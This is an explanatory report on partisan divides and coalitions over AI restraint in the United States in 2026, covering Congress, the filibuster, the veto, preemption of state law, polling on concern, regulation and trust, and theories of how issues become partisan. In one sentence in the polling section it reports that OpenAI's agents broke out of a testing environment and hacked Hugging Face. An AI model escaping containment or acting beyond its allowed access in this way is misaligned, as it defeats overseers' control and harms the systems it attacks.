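# Party Division and Cross-Party Coalitions over AI Restraint in the United States

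## What AI restraint means and how it becomes law in the United States

AI restraint is any binding limit on how people build, release or use artificial intelligence (AI), or on the data centers it needs. In the United States, such limits can come from Congress or state legislatures. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, lists a June executive order that directs officials to develop a voluntary framework with the leading AI developers. Companies don't have to follow a voluntary framework, so the order is not AI restraint under this definition.

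Support for AI restraint could divide along party lines, as support for climate policy did. A position has *partisan coding* once voters widely recognise it as belonging to one party. A limit on AI with partisan coding can still become law, because a party with enough votes can pass it over the other party's strong opposition, and a state under one party's control can legislate regardless of political opinion in Washington. How much the coding would hurt a limit's chances depends on the limit and on how many votes it needs from the other party.

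Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on whether political limits become law. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow AI development unintentionally, but a political limit is one of the few things that could slow it deliberately. A forecaster who ignores politics is in effect assuming that no such limit will pass, or that any that do will have little effect.

### What the limits apply to

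Proposals aimed at frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, vary widely in strength. The mildest require a company to write a safety plan for testing for dangers and containing them, and to report incidents in which a model does harm or gets out of control. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition* describes a somewhat stiffer state law that takes effect in January 2027. Under that law, model makers with revenue above $500 million must follow strict protocols to keep users from creating bioweapons or autonomous hacking tools, audit those efforts every year and report incidents promptly. In Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before a model's release. Her framework also includes mandatory incident reports and enforceable standards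 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, according to a post-election analysis in the National Law Review.

Licensing goes further than a reporting rule because a company must get the government's approval before it trains or releases a model, rather than just tell the authorities. The National Law Review mentions one version, a federal charter for AI firms modeled on a bank charter. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A pause would be stricter still, forbidding the training or release of models above some level of capability for a period. Any of these measures can be called an "AI safety bill", but their likely effects on the pace of development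 differ widely. For a large company, a reporting duty takes some staff time, while a halt order prevents it from deploying its product.

Liability law restrains developers more indirectly. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would create a federal right to sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. The prospect of having to pay damages might lead some companies to delay releasing a model, even though the bill would not require them to get permission first.

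Rules on use govern what people do with an AI model rather than the model itself. State legislatures have written most of them. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, in which 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it, and three limited the use of a person's likeness or voice. Ohio has since banned the use of AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission in order to sell a product or make intimate images. Other rules on use cover the use of software to hire, score and dismiss workers, and "companion" chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner and particularly worry parents.

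Developer rules and use rules can overlap. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which the state has since repealed and replaced, covered "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care, but it put duties on the companies that build the systems as well as on the landlords and employers who use them.

Limits on data centers, the warehouses of computers where companies train and run their models, cover where they can be built, who pays for their electricity and how the government taxes them. Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees want to roll back bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets companies write off equipment quickly. People who oppose a data center over power bills may have no opinion on whether advanced models are dangerous. But models need computing power, so enough local victories could slow frontier development anyway.

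A person can support one of these limits and oppose another without contradiction. An electrician might welcome a data center for the work but want to ban firing by algorithm. A parent might want chatbots kept away from children but think that licensing developers would let China take the lead in AI. The Trump administration also treats some limits differently from others. Executive Order 14365, its main instrument against state AI laws, exempts child-safety measures, and MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that states are therefore turning to companion-chatbot rules as a safer path. A claim that Republicans or Democrats favor "regulating AI" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which limits they support.

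### From bill to law

On 4 December 2026 Donald Trump, a Republican, is President, with a term that runs to January 2029, and Republicans still control both chambers of the outgoing Congress. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. On 1 December Lau and colleagues put those majorities at no less than 259–173 in the House of Representatives and 56–44 in the Senate, where the 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats. Two days later a recount in Minnesota gave Democrats another House seat, and CBS News, in *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*, projected 260–173. That total is not yet certified. Minnesota's canvassing board meets on 8 December, and the last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, according to ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US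 House district following recount* (2026).

A bill can be stopped at several stages, known as veto points, and the first is committee. According to FOX 5 DC's *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?* (2026), members of the majority party chair every standing committee, and the chairs decide which bills get a hearing, which advance to a drafting session (a "markup") and which amendments the members consider. The majority also gets about two-thirds of the committee staff and budget. After committee, the Speaker decides which bills reach the House floor, and the majority leader does the same in the Senate. So from January, a Republican bill to loosen AI rules can die because no Democratic chair schedules it. Lau and colleagues also relay a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

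The Senate filibuster is harder to get past. Most bills need only a simple majority at the final vote, but opponents can prolong debate so that the vote never comes. According to the U.S. Senate's history, ending debate through a procedure called cloture has required three-fifths of all senators since 1975. That is 60 of the current 100, and Democrats, with 56 seats, are four short. The filibuster now applies only to legislation, since a simple majority can end debate on nominations. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents can usually filibuster a bill twice, first on the motion to take it up and then on the bill itself. Each time, 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, and the vote normally comes on the second day of session after that, which matters when the calendar is crowded.

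There are two ways around the 60-vote rule, but neither helps much with AI. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending measures, needs only a simple majority. A tax on data centers might qualify, but a rule about safety audits probably would not. Democrats could also change the 60-vote rule itself by a simple majority. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene 2026) found current and incoming Democratic senators divided on doing so. Sarah Binder, a Brookings Institution scholar of the filibuster, doubts they will. She told Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, that ending the 60-vote rule would not overcome the President's veto, and that a future Republican majority could use the lower threshold for its own bills.

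The veto is the higher barrier. Once both chambers pass a bill, the President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, according to Alhurra's *Vetoes and Filibusters* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Trump said before the election that he would "become Mr. Veto" if he lost Congress, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". His administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates. If he is determined to stop a limit on AI, its supporters will therefore need 67 votes in the Senate rather than the 60 that end a filibuster.

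A provision that would fail alone can become law inside a must-pass bill, because a President who dislikes it has to veto everything else in the bill too. Such bills include the 12 annual appropriations bills, which the government needs to function properly, and the defense authorization bill that Congress passes every year. In late 2026, lawmakers were trying to attach limits on AI chip exports to the defense bill, and both the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. Opponents of restraint can use the same tactic. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* recounts that after the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI enforcement from a budget bill, House leaders planned to insert language overriding state AI laws into that year's defense bill. Resistance in both parties kept it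 out. Congress can also use appropriations to shape policy by choosing what to fund. Jones Walker's examples include technical staff at NIST and the federal government's lawsuits against state AI laws.

An executive order is a President's instruction to the executive branch and needs no vote. The election result leaves existing orders in force. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, and the draft national framework it called for followed on 20 March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). Congress could cancel the order by statute, but Trump could veto the statute. An order cannot easily override state law. The administration plans to challenge state AI laws in court, but Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) judges it "far from certain" that the effort will succeed, because its likely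 legal theories may face significant obstacles.

### Federal floors and ceilings on state law

States can restrict AI through their own legislatures and governors, without waiting for federal action. Governors can also block these bills, and California's Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed a major one on frontier developers in 2024. In 2025, Democratic lawmakers in New York and California enacted the country's most stringent safety restrictions on AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

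The federal government can override such laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The power comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, where the text of a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer this from the federal law's structure and purpose. In the Supreme Court's example of one form of implied preemption, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. No seller could obey both laws, so the state law would be preempted.

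A federal law can preempt state law by setting a floor or a ceiling. A floor overrides only weaker state rules and lets states set stricter ones. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which lets states allow less pollution than the federal standard but not more. A ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules than the federal one. Congress set a ceiling in 2016, less than a month after Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect. It barred states from requiring such labels and replaced Vermont's law with a far weaker federal standard.

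Where the text is unclear, judges decide which of the two Congress enacted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court threw out claims under state law that a carmaker should have fitted a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices. In a later case about rear seatbelts, the regulation also offered a choice, but the Court let the state claim proceed because preserving that choice was not a significant aim of the regulation. Drafters of an AI bill therefore have reason to include a savings clause, which names the state laws the bill leaves in force.

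Much of the argument in Congress over AI is about this choice. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that she wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe the new version as a floor that would preempt only less stringent state laws. They say it would also expand incident reporting and add audits for systems that help build their own successors. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. A company that would accept a single national rule gains much less from a floor, since California could still set stricter requirements.

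A federal statute preempting state AI laws has to go through the same committees, 60-vote threshold in the Senate and presidential review as any federal limit on AI. Deadlock in Washington would therefore block new federal limits but also leave state laws in force.

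## How far Republicans and Democrats differ on AI

A poll about AI can measure whether people worry about the technology, whether they want limits on it, whom they trust to set those limits, or which party they expect to handle it better. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others, though news reports often combine the answers into a single claim that AI divides or unites the parties. For example, a Democrat might want strict rules for AI developers but have no confidence in the Trump administration to write them, and a Republican might think AI is good for the country but still want safety tests before a company releases a model.

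The *partisan gap* on a question is the percentage of Republicans who give an answer minus the percentage of Democrats who give it, so a positive gap means the answer is more common among Republicans. In 2026 the gap ranges from zero to more than 30 points depending on the question, and its sign has flipped within two years on questions about concern and trust.

### Concern about AI

Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It counts independents who lean toward a party with that party. The table shows the percentage in each party who were more concerned than excited, and the gap between the parties, for each year.

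| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Republicans were clearly more worried about AI than Democrats through 2023. The gap shrank in 2024, and by 2025 it was 1 point, too small to be meaningful. By June 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

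Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI fell 10 points among Republicans and rose 10 points among Democrats, a 20-point swing in the gap between the parties. These changes cancelled out in the national figure, which was 52% in both years.

The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, and is now one point from the Democratic share. Almost all of the net change among Republicans was toward the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which rose from 31% to 40%.

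Most of the change since 2023 came from each party's ideological wing. Concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties showed no significant change. If liberals are about half of all Democrats, their 18-point rise accounts for about 9 points of the party's 10-point rise.

Pew Research Center found a similar reversal on jobs, but Democrats account for nearly all of it. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a gap of +12. In 2026 the figures were 68% and 75%, a gap of −7. A Republican politician who warns that AI will destroy jobs still agrees with about two-thirds of the party's supporters.

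The older pattern of more worry on the right may never have been strong. Dan Kahan, a Yale professor who studies how cultural values shape people's views of risk, told Axios in 2017 that people were slightly more concerned about AI the more conservative they were (*Could robots make us even more polarized?*). He called AI a "wild card" and thought it was hard to predict who would take which side if it became political.

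Pew's 2026 survey predates the disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI community. Polls that autumn mostly found larger gaps between the parties. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September, 64% of adults said the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). "Too fast" was the answer of 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points (Pointer, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, 2026). The poll sampled 2,140 adults from a panel designed to represent the population and had a margin of error of 2.9 points (Boston 25 News).

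In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differed more on other goals, with Republicans more likely to stress economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats more likely to stress environmental harm. Republicans therefore have more reason to hesitate when keeping AI under human control conflicts with growth or competition with China.

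The gap varies between polls, so the exact figure of 22 points should not be given too much weight. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question between 29 May and 1 June, and 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In July the figures were 68% and 56%, a gap of 12 points. A poll that interviews 600 people from each party has a margin of error of about 4 points on each party's figure and almost 6 on the difference between them, before any allowance for weighting. Sampling error could therefore easily explain the difference between the two YouGov gaps. It is unlikely to explain the difference between the AP-NORC gap and the first YouGov gap, but those polls also differ in pollster, wording and season, and we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

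ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a broader question between 9 and 13 October, whether AI is good or bad for society. The overall margin of error was 2 points. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said bad, a gap of −16, while 51% of Republicans said good. Respondents also rated the risk of several possible consequences. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and of AI eliminating many jobs. On human extinction, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk, a gap of −16. The widest gap was on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk. The parties have argued about inequality for decades, so these answers probably reflect that older disagreement as well as opinions about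 AI.

The gap between the parties on extinction risk depends on which answers are counted. Public First, a London polling company, asked 2,064 adults about the risk online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) sorts the answers by 2024 presidential vote, which differs slightly from party membership. There was no gap on the most extreme answer, with 17% on each side saying AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The next most extreme answer, a "significant" risk, drew 17% on the right and 26% on the left. Adding the two answers gives 34% and 43%, a gap of −9 points.

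Broad categories can hide such a difference. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) describe AI as "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats perceive a risk to society. But these percentages include everyone from "somewhat" to "very". If one party's supporters were mostly "somewhat" worried and the other's "very" worried, the totals could still match.

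### Support for limits

More Republicans want limits on AI than think it is bad. In the ABC News poll, 47% of them called AI bad for society, but 54% said the federal government isn't doing enough to regulate it. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, found that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the government to stay out and let the market decide. About three in four wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to follow. Those two options may differ greatly in strictness, since a law made up of broad principles might not restrain any company.

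The AI Policy Institute makes the strongest claim of agreement. It is a think tank that favors a more cautious approach to AI, and the heading of one chapter in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls partisan differences "negligible". Its June survey asked 1,007 likely voters about measures such as a guaranteed off switch and mandatory safety tests, and Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) lists the results by party. The institute has also asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release, with results in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

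News organizations have asked about limits in other ways. Fox News (2026) asked voters from 15 to 18 May whether AI policy should put protecting the public interest first. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked 1,000 likely voters in Georgia whether the US government should do more to regulate AI, as opposed to letting companies regulate themselves. The University of Georgia conducted that telephone survey for the newspaper from 7 to 15 October, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. The table lists these questions with Politico's question about a pause and two questions about data centers.

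| Position | Poll as reported by | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before release | Tech.co | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Don't build it until it is controllable | Tech.co | 84 | 83 | −1 |
| Require regulatory guardrails | Tech.co | 82 | 77 | −5 |
| Put the public interest first | Fox News | 83 | 77 | −6 |
| Create a formal government review before wide release | Fort Worth Star-Telegram | 76 | 64 | −12 |
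| Pause AI development (by 2024 vote) | The Blaze | 58 | 44 | −14 |
| Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 82 | 61 | −21 |
| Oppose a new data center in own community | ABC News | 81 | 58 | −23 |
| Federal government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | ABC News | 80 | 54 | −26 |
| Oppose more data centers (Georgia) | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 79 | 47 | −32 |

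Some of the widest gaps between the parties are over data centers. In Georgia, just under half of Republicans oppose them. Nationally, most Republicans would oppose a data center in their own community. But about 6 in 10 Republicans identify with Trump's MAGA movement, and 53% of that group favor building more data centers across the country. The gap between the parties also seems to be growing. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) describes a July survey by Public First in which opposition had risen in both parties over six months, but much faster among Democrats.

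Opposition to data centers also varies by geography, which complicates the party divide. In the ABC News poll, 78% of people in rural communities opposed a local data center, compared with 72% in suburbs and 69% in cities. Rural areas mostly vote Republican, so a Republican official there could face strong local opposition to a project that the national party supports.

### Is regulation a nonpartisan issue?

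Several pollsters say that support for regulating AI is bipartisan, or nearly so. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, called more regulation one of the few issues with similar support regardless of party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March and found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

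Majorities in both parties show less agreement when one is much larger than the other. ABC News asked a question close to Annenberg's and also found majorities in both parties, but the majority was 80% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. A small shift would erase the Republican majority. Neither party has the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster, so a limit needs support from both, and how firmly Republican voters back it matters more than how many Americans do.

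However, the 26-point gap probably overstates the disagreement about regulation itself. A question about whether the federal government is doing enough is also a question about the Trump administration's performance. A Republican who wants safety tests and believes Trump is handling the issue well could answer "about the right amount". The AI Policy Institute avoids this problem by asking about a measure without mentioning who is in charge, which is one reason to expect smaller gaps in its results.

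Those questions have their own weakness because they make agreement easy. Few people would oppose a guaranteed off switch if they weren't told of any drawback. In 2024 the institute had voters choose between a "careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving "as fast as possible" to be first. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75% of each party chose the careful approach. A year earlier, the institute had found that three in four of both parties agreed AI could eventually threaten human existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). When so many people in both parties agree with a statement, politicians can learn that the idea is popular, but the question is poorly suited to detecting the kind of shift that Pew measured over the same years.

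A poll's sponsor influences the results mainly by choosing the questions. The institute's item on a formal government review has a gap of −12, compared with zero for mandatory safety tests, although the two policies would overlap heavily in practice. One plausible reason is that the word "government" puts some Republicans off. Demand Progress (2025), a campaign group that opposes the preemption of state AI laws, went much further. It told Democratic respondents that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress, and then asked whether Democratic leaders should support it. The answers don't distinguish concern about state AI laws from dislike of Trump.

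Still, the agreement also appears in polls that advocacy groups didn't run. Fox News has no obvious interest in AI safety laws, and a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly direct its polls. Its gap of −6 is close to the institute's figure for guardrails. Support also stays high when a question mentions a drawback. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Even if every opponent was a Republican, only about 27% of Republicans were opposed, assuming Republicans are about a third of adults.

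The timing of a survey can also mislead. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a nationally representative poll, run by academics in April 2025, that found fairly consistent apprehension about AI across the parties. That was accurate for 2025, when Pew's gap was −1. But Republicans were becoming less worried and Democrats more so, and a single poll taken as the two parties crossed could not distinguish the crossing from lasting agreement.

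Agreement also depends on what a limit would involve. In the same Fox News poll that found a 6-point gap on protecting the public, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. A domestic testing rule would therefore start with support in both parties, but a treaty to slow AI development probably wouldn't. Voters in both parties reject the strongest form of preemption, which would bar states from regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, only 16% of voters support it, with support highest among Republicans at 20%. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

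So the claim holds for general safety requirements but not for data centers or international coordination. Even on safety requirements, Republican support looks softer when a question mentions the government or Trump.

### Trust in government and companies

The party gap in trust has reversed even more sharply than the gap in concern. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%, as shown in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The gap (Republicans minus Democrats) thus moved 29 points in two years, from +16 to −13. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was President for the first survey and Trump for the second, so the answers at least partly measure what people think of whoever is in office. This also explains how Democrats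 can be more in favor of regulation but less confident in the government's ability to regulate effectively.

Even with their own party in power, most Republicans doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. Overall distrust changed much less than distrust within each party, since the total can stay steady when the parties switch positions, as in Pew's figures on concern. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

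Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their opinion of AI companies, after nearly agreeing in 2024. Pew Research Center found that year that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the figures were 53% and 65%. Both parties express more suspicion when the wording is harsher. In the December 2025 poll by Demand Progress, 74% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Only 18% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats trusted companies to give enough priority to safety.

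In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies' reputations, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Republicans also rate Nvidia, Meta and X higher than Democrats do, by a growing margin. In the same survey, 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, so the newspaper goes too far in concluding that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of such companies.

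Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products after it refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so there is no earlier score to show whether the dispute changed how voters judge the company.

### Which party voters trust on AI

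*Issue ownership* is voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Neither party has secure ownership of AI as an issue, and poll results depend heavily on whether respondents can answer "neither".

Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, according to The Washington Times (2026), with a question that let them favour neither party. RankedBrief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* (2026) reports that 20% chose the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither, while 24% thought the two were about the same. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster, told NBC that the issue was "up for grabs".

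Many people aren't sure which party handles AI better. In *Party Handling of Issues*, an undated set of YouGov results, 20% chose the Republicans and 18% the Democrats, while 33% weren't sure. On health care, which the parties have fought over for much longer, only 13% weren't sure and the Democrats led by 15 points.

Some polls suggest that the public has moved toward the Democrats. In April the public split about evenly when ABC News and its partners asked which party people trusted more to handle AI. By October, ABC News reports, the Democrats led by 26% to 19%, though 49% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a survey of 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September, describes the party's advantage as "significant". The AP-NORC poll a few days later fits that description less well, since Pointer gives its result as 23% for the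 Democrats, 21% for the Republicans and 39% for neither. Another midterm poll, covered in Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*, found that 51% agreed with neither party's approach to AI policy. The Democrats may have a small lead, but "neither" is a more common answer than either party in most polls that offer it.

Only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 in each party said neither was, according to Boston 25 News.

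The parties differ much more over Trump's handling of AI. In the ABC News poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of it and 80% of MAGA Republicans approved. Among the remaining Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved. These non-MAGA Republicans, about 4 in 10 of the party, are the most likely to welcome limits that Trump opposes.

Few people were voting on AI, at least before the summer's incidents. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Echelon Insights (2026) put the latter figure at 4% in June, compared with 46% for the cost of living. At that point, a politician from either party could have changed position on AI without losing many votes.

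## How a new issue becomes partisan

In mid-2026 few voters ranked AI among their top issues, and neither party had secure ownership of it, so the issue had no fixed party sides yet. Political scientists have several accounts of how it might become partisan. Some suggest that a few leaders could make opposition to AI safety rules a party position within months, while others suggest that voters' existing views limit what leaders can do.

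### Do leaders or voters move first?

Edward Carmines and James Stimson set out the standard account in *Issue Evolution* (1989), a study of how race came to divide the American parties. In the political scientist Kyle Saunders's summary, in *AIPolitics 18*, party leaders took distinct positions on race after 1964, for strategic reasons, and voters followed. Leaders influence voters through *elite cues*, signals from a party leader or another trusted figure that show supporters which side their party is on. Few people have time to study a bill on model audits, and a cue from a party they already trust helps them form an opinion quickly.

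Party cues seem to matter more when the parties are far apart. In experiments published in 2013, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus gave people arguments about a policy and varied the information about the parties. People told that the parties were polarized relied more on their own party's endorsement and less on the substance of the arguments. They were also more confident in their opinions.

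If the leaders-first account is right, voters will follow their party's leaders on AI. Republicans who now want safety tests would stop supporting them after a sustained campaign against the tests from their own side, and might support them again if their leaders changed their minds.

Saunders has argued for decades that this account is incomplete, so he takes a side in the dispute he describes. In a 1998 article and later work, he and Alan Abramowitz argued that voters sort themselves into parties at least as much as leaders pull them. *Sorting* is the process by which party and opinion line up, either because people adopt their party's position or because they move to the party that already holds theirs. Abramowitz and Saunders stressed the second route. As the parties' leaders drew apart from the 1970s to the 1990s, liberals could see more clearly that they belonged with the Democrats,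 and conservatives that they belonged with the Republicans. On this view, people with settled commitments about technology, job losses and regulation will end up in the party whose leaders share them, regardless of who runs AI policy now.

Both accounts require leaders to take clear positions, but they differ over whether a voter who disagrees with the party then changes opinion or changes party. The speed of a shift helps to distinguish the two, because people change parties slowly. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans concerned about AI fell from 59% to 49% between 2023 and 2026. If the people who left the party in those years were typical of it and the newcomers were half as likely to be concerned, about a third of the party would have had to turn over in three years to produce that fall. Most of the change therefore probably came from people who stayed Republican and changed their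 answer. A leader, the news or their own use of AI could have changed their minds.

AI might also join existing partisan conflicts rather than become a separate dispute. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects it to "sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did". He was replying to the economist Arnold Kling, who thinks activist Democrats will add hostility to AI to their existing causes. The two largely agree about ordinary voters, but Saunders sees AI splitting donors, officials and activists within both parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and the technology investor Reid Hoffman, for example, are on the same side in elections but far apart on AI.

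Voters can take sides on AI because of an old conflict, without any argument about the technology itself. Saunders attributes part of the Democrats' dislike of AI to the people they see in charge of it, such as Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. He also suggests that a slower cause is AI's threat to the value of a college degree, since graduates now form the core of the Democratic coalition. But he concedes that the second explanation has a problem, because older Democrats are more hostile to AI, while younger and more educated Democrats, whose degrees are arguably most exposed, are slightly more favorable.

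Saunders describes a result that would count against his account. If unemployment rose by about two percentage points with AI clearly to blame, or if the revolt against data centers became much wider, and voters still didn't divide over AI within an election or two, he would conclude that the split had only ever been a dispute among donors.

The remaining possibility is that people trust a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government that oversees it. If so, opinion in both parties would flip when the presidency changes parties. If a Democrat took office in January 2029, Democrats would become more favorable to AI and Republicans less favorable, even if no leader had said anything new about it.

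### What divides legislators

Legislators have to take positions on AI bills before most voters have heard of the bills. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines why some bills became partisan and others didn't in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when the parties had few clear positions on AI. It identifies four possible triggers.

Whether a new issue becomes partisan depends partly on how a bill's supporters define the problem. Legislators in both parties are open to a problem that seems new, such as software whose workings nobody can inspect. If supporters instead present AI as worsening an old and already partisan problem, such as racial discrimination, legislators return to their parties' existing positions. The choice of policy tool also matters. Formal regulation or a new agency revives the argument about the size of government, while requiring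 companies to tell people when they use AI places little burden on anyone.

The people who testify and lobby on a bill can also set off a partisan response. Both parties will listen to a university researcher on a specific question, but when civil-rights groups oppose a chamber of commerce, legislators recognize a familiar fight. Finally, the response depends on which established policy area the bill falls into. Political scientists call such an area, with its regular lobbyists, habits of thought and favored solutions, a *policy subsystem*. AI did not have its own, so a bill about an algorithm could fall under criminal justice, education or consumer protection, and would become subject to that area's disputes.

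Because AI touches many policy areas, a bill's supporters have some choice about which area to present it under. Jacobson and colleagues call the strategic use of this choice *subsystem shopping*. It resembles "venue shopping", in which campaigners look for the friendliest institution, such as a court instead of a legislature, but a subsystem shopper can stay in the same legislature and change what its members think the bill is about.

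The researchers began by emailing a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. The table shows some of the answers by party.

| Legislators' view | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | −6 |
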